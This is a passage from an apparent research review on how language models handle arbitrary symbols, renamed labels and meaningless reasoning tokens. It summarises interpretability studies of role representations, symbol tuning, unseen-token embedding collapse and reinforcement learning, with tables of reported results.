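They also tested whether the steps needed the letters by telling GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of direct answers, even when the prompt told the model to think of the right letter without writing it down. The model had as many steps as before but no written record of the letters, so the gain must have come from what the steps contained. The reasoning in the worked example mattered much less, since filling it with errors left accuracy about the same, in line with Wang and colleagues' results.

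### Steps without ordinary meaning

Nobody had trained GPT-4 to make use of asterisks, but models can learn to benefit from steps that would be useless to a human reader. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found this by training transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens.

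For each training maze, a standard search algorithm called A* produced a record of its search. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. Some models learned to write each maze's own record before the path. Others learned from records that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that the steps described the wrong maze. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes, and the researchers counted any legal path to the goal as correct:

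| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained only on the paths for the mazes without loops solved 10.0% of them. Training on the swapped records therefore greatly improved accuracy, even though their steps were never valid for the given maze. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths had a similar effect on models already trained on correct records. In the random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

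The study does not establish how irrelevant steps help. The network may do some computation at every token it writes, which later tokens can use whatever the earlier tokens were. A long record would then provide extra processing even if nobody could read the solution from it. Correct records may also have a disadvantage, since a model that depends on them can be misled by its own mistakes. Some chains reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a solution. Consistency also seems to matter, since accuracy first fell and then rose as the share of swapped records increased.

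These results carry over only partly to large pre-trained models. The maze models had never learned ordinary language, so their tokens had no everyday meaning to lose. The swapped records also kept the usual vocabulary and format of a search, so the experiment removed the steps' relevance to the problem but not their meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from the pre-trained Qwen3-8B, which shows that the effect is not confined to tiny networks trained from scratch, but Qwen3-8B also had extra training on the task. Without such training, GPT-4 gained nothing from writing asterisks, and text-davinci-002 did worse after examples with irrelevant steps than after examples with no steps. Although training can make irrelevant steps useful, the steps of a general-purpose model may still be relevant to its answers.

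In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 initially meaningless tokens to pre-trained models. They trained the models to write up to 128 of these tokens before answering, instead of a chain of thought in words. In the first phase of training, the model processed a problem, a worded solution, some new tokens and the answer. The researchers blocked the answer from drawing on the worded solution directly, so any help from it had to pass through the new tokens. The next phase left out the worded solution. After three rounds of this warm-up, reinforcement learning rewarded sequences that led to good answers.

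These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with its built-in reasoning mode off:

| Model | Correct answers | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Trained with worded steps | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| New tokens, without the warm-up | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, with the warm-up | 90.8% | 144 |

Accuracy with the new tokens was within 2 points of accuracy with worded steps, at less than a tenth of the length. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before the model answered, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the same as before training. Shuffling the worded steps lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. The order of the new tokens thus seems to carry information, although a shuffled sequence is also unlike anything in training and might disrupt the model for that reason alone.

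This is good evidence that a large pre-trained model can store useful information in symbols that began with no meaning. It is weaker evidence about labels such as r1 and r2, which a model has to use the first time they appear in a prompt. The new tokens became useful only through long training that drew on solutions written in words. Without the warm-up, the model did no better than before. By the end of training, the tokens had a learned meaning, even if no human reader could say what it was.

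The problems and answers also stayed in ordinary language. On AIME'25, a much harder mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 24.4% after training with the new tokens and 25.6% after training with worded steps. With the new tokens, it wrote an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, but Ramji and colleagues allowed at most 128 of these to be new ones. The other 3,300 or so must have been in the answer, where the model could still reason in words.

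## How the network represents variables, validity and plausibility

To use a new symbol correctly, a model has to keep track of both which symbol it is and what role it plays in the problem. Researchers can't learn how a model does this from test scores, but with an open model they can record the numbers inside the network, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### How information moves through a transformer

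A transformer has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its input. The vector passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare it to a shared memory, because later layers can use what earlier ones have added. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every possible next token.

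Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. One part of a head determines which earlier positions to draw on, and another part determines what to copy from them. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later, a type of head called an induction head matches the two occurrences and copies the word that followed the first, "Sally". It could do the same with nonsense strings, but only if the same string occurs twice. It can't apply an abstract pattern to new tokens.

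Activation patching tests what a vector or a head's output contributes. Researchers run the model on two prompts and replace one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the answer changes as expected, the head's output carried the information in question and the model used it.

### An abstract pattern in arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

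> iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest; ks ixe …

The first and third tokens of each example match, so the pattern is ABA and the next token should be "ks". If the second and third tokens matched instead (ABB), the answer would be "ixe". Neither "ks" nor "ixe" appears in the complete examples, so an ordinary induction head can't solve the problem. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, and Llama got 95% of the answers right.

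Yang and colleagues found evidence of three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. The third token, "iac", matches the first, so these heads add a vector for role A at its position. They do the same for "ptest".
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt. They draw on the third position of each complete example, where role A is stored, and predict that role A comes next.
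3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the token with role A in the incomplete example and copy it, which gives "ks".

To separate a token from its role, the researchers paired this prompt with one that follows the ABB pattern:

> ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest; ixe ks …

The answer to the second prompt is again "ks", and its complete examples again end in "iac" and "ptest", but these two tokens now have role B. The researchers copied the early heads' output at these positions from the second prompt into the first. If the output represented only the tokens, copying it would change nothing. If it represented their roles, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and favour "ixe". The model did shift towards "ixe". Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, the copied output can't simply have carried over an answer.

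Testing the retrieval heads required a different pair of prompts, both with the ABA pattern but with the last two tokens swapped. The next role is A in both, but the next token is "ks" in one and "ixe" in the other. Patching these late heads shifted the model's prediction towards the other prompt's token, so they carry the token itself.

The patching score measures how far the model's preference moves from one token to the other, so a head can score well without changing the final answer. Switching heads off provides stronger evidence that the model needs them. As the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. With low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get this effect. Each test used only 20 prompts, but the difference between disabling high-scoring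 and low-scoring heads was large.

In an extended version of the study, Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in models from three of four families. The exception was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which also did poorly on the task. Two kinds of analogy problem produced a similar sequence of stages, though Yang and colleagues note that different tasks may use different heads. A model may therefore have several such mechanisms rather than a general one for any set of symbols.

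A model can also have the mechanism and still give wrong answers. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the three stages in models that had seen too few examples to be accurate. With one example in the prompt, patching in activations from a run with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Low accuracy on a renamed problem may likewise mean the prompt activates the mechanism only weakly. This would fit Pashby's finding that small changes to a prompt could close the gap between ordinary and invented words.

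### Words and roles as separate vectors

ABA patterns have only two roles, whereas a sentence or a program has many. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence would discard their roles, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoids this by combining each word with its role before adding.

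Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which gives a small grid. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 0 / 2 0 | 0 3 / 0 1 | 1 3 / 2 1 |
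| Dogs chase cats | 3 0 / 1 0 | 0 1 / 0 2 | 3 1 / 1 2 |

The slash separates the rows of each grid. Adding only the words' vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but adding the grids gives a different result for each. With roles this simple, each word has its own column. In a real network, the roles would be spread over all the numbers, and nobody could recognise them by looking.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, called DISCOVER, approximates the network's vectors with the equation

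vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a "filler", such as a word or number, each r is that filler's role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b convert the resulting grid into a vector of the right size. The researchers decide which fillers and roles an input contains, then adjust the values in the equation until its output is close to the network's vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the equation's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

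They applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The equation replaced the vectors for the varying part of the input at every layer. In the version that worked best, each token's vector also contained the tokens before it, with roles such as "second letter in the list x". Accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the model's own on every task.

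A flexible equation might fit the vectors even if the model did not combine words and roles in this systematic way. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the fitting data, which could include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network stored "scientist as subject" as a single item, the equation could not predict its vector. But it predicted left-out combinations much better than chance on all six tasks except arithmetic. The word and the role must therefore contribute separately to the vector, which is required for a solver that works the same way whatever the names are.

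The researchers also edited the model's vectors directly. In −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the vector for "3" in its role in the equation and added the one for "8" in the same role. The model should then answer −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept a word but changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", changing the role of "polite" made the model rewrite the sentence as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

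To change a number or word, editing only that token's vectors usually worked almost as well as editing other tokens' vectors too. Changing a role often failed unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens. The model apparently stores a token's identity mostly in that token's vectors but spreads the structure of the input across many tokens, so an error in representing structure could affect several tokens at once.

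These results are strong evidence that a language model can represent roles separately from words, but they don't show that it can do this with new symbols. The left-out combinations weren't used to fit the equation, but GPT-OSS had presumably seen "scientist" as a subject many times in training. All the words in the test were familiar single tokens. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest that networks might develop structured representations only for combinations they have encountered.

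### When training keeps each token in one role

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what kind of training data leads a network to represent roles separately. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example per prompt. For example, given "tok13 tok49 tok13 tok7 tok22", the network should answer "tok7".

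For each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts. The difference between these averages represents the difference in role. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, leaving the input tokens unchanged. In the example, the answer should then switch from "tok7" to "tok22". The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network gives the other rule's answer after this swap. A high flip rate shows that the network represents the role in a way that works with different tokens and affects its answer.

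| Training condition | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Roles per token | Always the same role: near 0% | Either role: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

When half the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B, the third token was enough to identify the rule. If it is one of the B tokens, the pattern must be ABB and the answer is the last token in the prompt. A network that learns this doesn't have to compare tokens, and its accuracy on familiar data was still close to 100%. But when the researchers swapped the two halves' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens gave wrong answers.

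Models may depend on learned meanings because of how words are used in their training text. In ordinary text, "aunt" nearly always refers to the same relation, so a model can predict the next word from what it has learned about aunts, without a rule from the prompt. The letter x stands for something different in each algebra problem, so the model has to infer its role from the context. A model trained on both kinds of text could treat x as a variable but still rely on the learned meaning of "aunt".

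The explanation fits conflicting versions better than renamed ones. Swapping the roles of the A and B tokens is like making "+" mean subtraction, which lowered most models' accuracy more than unknown symbols did. A label like r19 had no single role in training that could mislead the model, so the difficulty it causes needs another explanation, such as the extra work of keeping similar labels apart.

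Vocabulary size also complicates the comparison with large models. Networks with a large vocabulary answered the reversed prompts correctly even when every token had kept the same role in training, perhaps because comparing tokens was easier than learning a separate association for each one. Commercial language models have vocabularies of well over 10,000 tokens, but many fail when a prompt swaps the meanings of familiar symbols. Fixed roles may matter more in real text because words carry far more information than the A and B tokens did.

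The jump from 5% to 95% may not be due only to the number of rules. The two rules were patterns of three tokens, while the ten rules were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCBB, and the longer patterns may themselves have led the network to compare tokens. The 98% and 5% figures are also hard to reconcile, because both seem to come from networks with 100 tokens, two rules and no fixed roles.

The timing of the measurement may explain this discrepancy. Li and Webb found that networks with small vocabularies first learned a shortcut, and that their flip rate rose sharply only when training continued long after they had become accurate. In a test with 50 tokens, a much smaller network skipped the shortcut phase and had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate. Good performance on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence of which method a network has learned, and further training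 can replace one method with another.

The design of the network mattered less than the data. A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to become accurate. The small transformers only partly reproduced what Yang and colleagues found in Llama, because they developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how a network learns to recognise roles.

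A model also has to track which facts belong together, which researchers call binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall", because that word followed Bob. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that language models add the same internal tag to a person and their attribute, then use the tag to find the answer. Li and Webb found a similar mechanism in their small networks. Swapping the tags changed the answer every time when any token could be either a person or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each token was always one or the other. This test had only two pairs, whereas Tang and colleagues' family prompts contained about 60 facts.

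### Validity and plausibility point in similar directions

The validity of an argument and the truth of its conclusion can be correlated in training, just as a token and its role can. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested whether models distinguish the two properties. Its 1,280 syllogisms use groups of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Some of the valid arguments have false conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats", and some of the invalid ones have true conclusions.

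Their measure of the content effect avoids the problem of counting a general preference for "valid" or "invalid" as bias. Let A be accuracy on a group of syllogisms. Then:

content effect = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

Each subtraction compares arguments of equal validity, so a model that calls everything valid has a content effect of zero. These are the results for ten open models, in percentage points, on the 30% of the syllogisms set aside for testing:

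| Model | Content effect, direct answer | Content effect, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 21.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 12.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 18.2 | 2.1 |

A chain of thought raised accuracy in all ten models and reduced the content effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, which had little to begin with. Maraia and colleagues' combined scores did not show how much of the improvement came from higher accuracy and how much from a smaller content effect.

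To find how a model represents validity, the researchers recorded its vector just before it gave its verdict on each argument. The validity direction is the average vector for arguments the model called valid minus the average for those it called invalid. They found the plausibility direction in the same way from single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model called true or false. They used the model's verdicts, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what it treated as valid or true.

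Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the two models the study examined most closely, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. At a similarity of 0.6, moving a vector ten units in the plausibility direction also moves it six units in the validity direction. Evidence that a conclusion is true could therefore push the model towards calling the argument valid.

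Steering, which means adding a vector to the network's activations or subtracting one as it runs, confirmed that this overlap can affect answers. In late layers, the validity vector could reverse nearly all of a model's judgements of validity. The plausibility vector, which came from a different task, could also reverse more than 75% of these judgements in at least one layer of every model except Qwen3-4B, where the figure was about 50%. The validity vector affected judgements of truth in the same way.

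The overlap might partly reflect a more general sense of correctness, since "valid" and "true" both mean that a claim has passed a test. As controls, the researchers used the directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower categories. Neither aligned closely with validity, which rules out an effect common to all two-way judgements. But neither control is about correctness, so a direction for correct versus incorrect sums would be a more demanding comparison.

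The content effect was larger when alignment was closer. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger (95% interval 1.0 to 10.1), so the direction of the relationship is clear but its size is uncertain.

Alignment does not explain why a chain of thought makes the content effect much smaller, because the two directions were about as closely aligned with a chain of thought as without one. A chain of thought may instead reduce the bias by strengthening the logical evidence. The researchers plotted the vectors for only one model, and in that model the vectors for valid and invalid arguments were much further apart after a chain of thought, with fewer borderline cases. Plausibility would then change fewer verdicts, even if its influence were just as strong. This explanation also fits Lampinen and colleagues'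 finding that belief affected models' answers mainly when the logic was hard.

The researchers then used steering to reduce the bias. They averaged the model's vectors over all the validity problems, subtracted the average over all the plausibility problems, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect of direct answers fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Steering therefore made the model less influenced by belief but not much better at logic.

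For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points, and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% may be an error, because the paper gives the same figure for this model with a chain of thought. The researchers chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which may have made the method look better than it would on new problems.

They suggest that the overlap comes from training data, because most valid arguments that people write have true premises and therefore true conclusions. A model that rarely encounters a valid argument for a false conclusion gains little from separating the two properties. The study did not test this, but the suggestion resembles Li and Webb's result for tokens that always had the same role.

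### Approximate roles in a long chain of thought

A network can represent roles and still depend on the words that fill them. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of Llama's symbol abstraction heads and found that they mainly reflected a token's role but also preserved some information about which token it was. The same was true of the symbolic induction heads. The researchers suggest that this could explain some content effects. They did not test whether this information changes answers, but it could let familiar words influence a mostly abstract mechanism.

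McCoy and colleagues found another sign that the structure is approximate. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produced for the sentence's final full stop. The network perfectly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from middle-layer vectors, and 96% from DISCOVER's approximations of those vectors. The equation seems to have captured the structure while removing irregularities that caused mistakes. McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models are close to being symbol systems, but not exactly symbol systems.

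Transformers don't have to be imprecise in this way. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky et al. (2025) translated programs directly into networks to design a type of transformer that can carry out a purely abstract task. Their result shows what such networks can compute, but not whether training would produce them.

Errors compound in a long derivation, so small imperfections matter more there than in the tests described here, most of which needed a single prediction or a short answer. None of these studies followed a role through a long chain of thought. Researchers could do so by giving an open reasoning model a renamed family problem and swapping the internal roles of r1 and r2 partway through its reasoning. If the model relies on those roles, its later steps should apply the rules as if the labels were swapped. Repeating the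 test with "parent" and "female" would show whether familiar words make the model harder to redirect.

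## How training and formal notation change the dependence

More varied training data led small networks to represent roles in a way that worked with any token. If large pre-trained models respond similarly, the meaning gap comes partly from their training and not only from the transformer's design. Experiments that change a model's training but keep its design can test this. Another approach is to move the derivation into formal notation, where names matter less or not at all.

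### Labels with swapped or missing meanings

The earliest of these experiments tested classification with direct answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 solved examples of each class in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. One version swapped the labels, so every positive review in the examples was labelled "negative". Another used the labels "foo" and "bar".

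The researchers scored the swapped version against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score low. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with swapped ones. It therefore followed the swapped labels at most 77.5% of the time, about 13 points below its accuracy with correct labels. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings. Size was not the only factor, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to chance.

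Larger models also lost less accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels. Swapped labels were almost always harder than these meaningless ones. On film reviews, the difference was 74 points for text-curie-001, a medium-sized model. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that the open LLaMa and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with swapped labels.

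Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues describe the use of arbitrary labels as "a form of true symbolic reasoning". This description is too strong, because only the labels lost their meaning and the models could still understand the input text. When the researchers also replaced every word of the input with another word, even the largest models fell to chance on almost every task. People would probably fail too, since they would have to unscramble the whole vocabulary from a few examples.

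Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM is more informative, because the two have the same design but Google trained Flan-PaLM further on tasks phrased as instructions. This training made models better at using meaningless labels but worse at overriding the meaning of misleading ones. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", it raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy by 9.6 points. But no Flan-PaLM model followed swapped labels more often than chance, whereas some PaLM models did, scoring as low as 31% against the true labels.

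### Training on arbitrary labels

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts whose labels gave no clue to the task. They took 22 existing datasets, removed the instructions and drew new labels from about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and irrelevant words. In one training prompt, "4348" meant that a statement follows from a text and "forests" meant that it does not:

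| Text, in summary | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped tiger attacked three people at San Francisco Zoo | "A tiger attacked three people in San Francisco." | 4348 |
| Three million Afghans fled after the Soviet invasion of 1979 | "Afghanistan was invaded by the Soviet Union in 1979." | 4348 |
| The Conservatives gained 33 seats in the 2005 election | "In the May 2005 general election Conservatives got 33 seats." | forests |
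| David Millar crashed but kept the leader's jersey in the Tour de France | "Tour de France winner is likely to lose the crown." | forests |
| New Zealand's exam authority discourages anything but full English | "Full English is recommended by New Zealand's Qualifications Authority." | ? |

The answer is "4348", and the model can find it only by working out what the examples have in common. (Gaining 33 seats is not the same as getting 33 in total.)

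The researchers then tested the models on eleven new tasks, using labels that had not occurred in this training. These are the average scores when the prompt included instructions, first with meaningful and then with arbitrary labels:

| Model | Before symbol tuning | Gap | After symbol tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 / 42.4 | 21.5 | 57.6 / 58.2 | −0.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 / 57.0 | 17.3 | 75.5 / 71.4 | 4.1 |
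| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 / 70.7 | 11.5 | 84.4 / 80.0 | 4.4 |

In the two larger models, the gap shrank because accuracy with arbitrary labels rose. The smallest model also got worse with meaningful labels, which accounts for about 6 of the 22 points by which its gap shrank. An equal amount of extra training on ordinary instructions raised accuracy with arbitrary labels by only 2 to 3 points, so most of the improvement must have come from the arbitrary labels in the training data. This is direct evidence that the network's design does not fix the size of the gap. In the largest model, however, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 15.2 points when the prompt had no instructions.

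Symbol tuning raised the largest model's score on swapped labels from 20.7% to 54.7%, counting answers as correct when they followed the swap. Guessing would score 50%. After tuning, the models stopped defaulting to the labels' usual meanings, but on average they did not reliably follow the new ones.

The training data contained no chains of thought, because the researchers did not know how best to replace intermediate steps with symbols. Symbol tuning mostly left chain-of-thought accuracy unchanged on two standard benchmarks, but both use ordinary language. The study therefore does not show whether symbol tuning would make written steps more useful on renamed problems.

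### Names that never occurred in training

Symbol tuning used numbers, letters and words that had already appeared in the model's training data. Tokens that never appear in training cause a more basic problem. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to solve logic problems with a chain of thought. A very short problem might give the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, then ask whether B is true. The network lists the known facts, applies a rule, adds the new fact and repeats. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of the training data and used them as names in the test.

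A standard network failed when even one name was new. It had learned never to write a token that was absent from its training text, so it left the name out of its steps or replaced it with a familiar one. The researchers added attention heads that copy input tokens directly to the output. When the training names were varied enough, the modified network could handle one new name, but it still failed when every name was new.

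Part of the reason is that the vectors of unseen tokens become nearly identical during training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step and so also shrinks the differences between these vectors. Ordinarily, training on a token counteracts this by giving it a vector of its own, but an unseen token gets no such training. Lazić and colleagues proved that each step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' output vectors by at most

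1 − λη + ηr²p

Here λ is the weight decay strength, η is the training step size, r is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token on the training data. As training lowers the probability of these tokens, p approaches zero and the factor drops below 1. If λη were 0.001 and p were negligible, the distance would fall to at most 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps and to under 1% after 5,000. The proof covers a simple training method, but the researchers observed a similar collapse with AdamW, which developers often use to train transformers.

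The researchers prevented the collapse by either keeping every token's random starting vector fixed or replacing all the vectors with new random ones every 100 steps. Random vectors with many dimensions point in very different directions, so the network can tell new names apart. When the training names were varied enough, both methods worked even if every name in a problem was new, and the copying heads improved accuracy further. Neither method is an easy solution for a general-purpose model, which benefits from learning a suitable vector for each word.

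The collapse probably explains little of the difficulty with labels like r1 or "yufevh", because models have seen the tokens in these labels many times. It does occur in large models, though. Google reserved 99 tokens in its Gemma 3 models and left them unused. In the smallest model, these tokens' vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01.

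Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on logic problems. It reached 90% accuracy in about 500 training steps when the names in the problems were letters or English adjectives, but took about 5,000 when they were unused tokens. Adjectives had no clear advantage over letters. For this task, being able to tell the names apart seems to have mattered much more than knowing what they meant.

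### Training on chains of arbitrary symbols

In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) asked how many training examples should include written steps when the symbols have no meaning. Each prompt contained 39 solved examples of a hidden rule, plus a new input. Each input had four abstract tokens, from which the rule produced three intermediate tokens and then an answer. Some examples showed the intermediate tokens, while others showed only the answer.

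A 12-layer transformer trained with the steps shown in every example came to depend on them. It solved about 93% of the test problems when all the examples in the prompt showed their steps, but 18% when none did. Another network, trained on a mixture in which an average of a third of the examples showed their steps, solved 78% when the examples in the test prompt showed only answers. In each case, the researchers made the network write out steps for the new problem.

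They also tested pre-trained Qwen 2.5 models on words made of random letters, using a rule that cut up the words and shifted their letters. Before extra training, all eight models scored zero, including two that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The limit of 1,000 tokens may have cut those two off, since they usually write long chains of thought. After training on 1,000 prompts, a model with 7 billion parameters scored up to 67.5%, while one with 1.5 billion scored at most about 15%.

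The larger model's improvement shows that training can make written steps useful on strings with no ordinary meaning. But the training and test problems used the same kind of string operation, so the model may have learned that operation rather than a general way of finding rules. The study had no version with meaningful words, so it cannot show whether the gap shrank. Both intermediate words were right in about 30% of the larger model's 3,248 wrong answers, so correct steps did not guarantee a correct answer.

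### What reinforcement learning contributes

Reasoning models generally lose less accuracy than other models when names change, and newer ones have done much better on renamed planning tasks. The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the dependence is only correlational, because the models also differ in size, training data and date. A direct test would measure how much accuracy one pre-trained model loses when names change, train it by reinforcement learning and measure the loss again. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

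The closest comparison comes from Thimmaiah and colleagues' short programs. Three of the models they tested descend from the same pre-trained network, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. These are their scores with a chain of thought and the 36-rule notation:

| Model | Usual symbols | Rare script | Gap | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77% | 56% | 21 points | 8% |
| R1-Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 93% | 72% | 21 points | 21% |
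| QwQ 32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 98% | 82% | 16 points | 71% |

QwQ was much more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in every version, but its gap between the usual symbols and the rare script was only 5 points smaller, which could be chance with 162 programs. In relative terms, the gap grew, from about twice as many errors with the rare script as with the usual symbols for Qwen 2.5 to nine times as many for QwQ. QwQ improved far more with swapped symbols, but its high score there depended on the notation of the rules. Alibaba may also have changed more than the reinforcement learning, so even this comparison does not isolate its effect.

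Other research suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a pre-trained model's reply can make it perform nearly as well as the version trained by reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 arithmetic word problems that a small Qwen model solved only after such training. With random sampling, the model without this training solved 23.5% of them in a single attempt and all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky, because only the final number had to be right. Longer training also raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after it had seemed to level off, so the study does not rule out that reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

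If this account holds for renamed problems, a pre-trained model may already be able to apply the rule for r19 but rarely do so until training encourages it to work through the steps. Neither study tested this. *AbstRaL* (2025) trained models to solve word problems in abstract form, and those without reinforcement learning scored far lower than those with it on both original and altered questions. The alterations changed numbers and wording or added distractions, but kept the problems in ordinary language.

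Training a model on arbitrary names does not always let it plan as well as it does with ordinary names. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains. With ordinary names, it produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains. Another version, trained on problems in which labels such as "a_0" and "p_3" gradually replaced the names, did much worse. The labels changed from one problem to the next, so the model could not memorise what each action did and had to use the definitions each time. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both meaningful names and consistent labels.

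Neither model solved any problem from two domains that were absent from training. Belcamino and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for plans that a checking program accepted. Accuracy levelled off after half as many passes through the data as ordinary training needed, but remained zero on the two new domains. They used ordinary names for this part of the study, so it provides no evidence about the meaning gap.

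### Leaving the derivation to a solver

A conventional logic program doesn't use the meanings of names, and one scored 100% on Tang and colleagues' deduction problems. But such a program needs its input in formal notation, and most problems are written in ordinary language. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built *Logic-LM*, in which a language model translates each problem into formal notation, a conventional solver derives the answer, and another step turns the result back into words.

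One of their problems concerns five books on a shelf. The sentence "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes

blue_book > yellow_book

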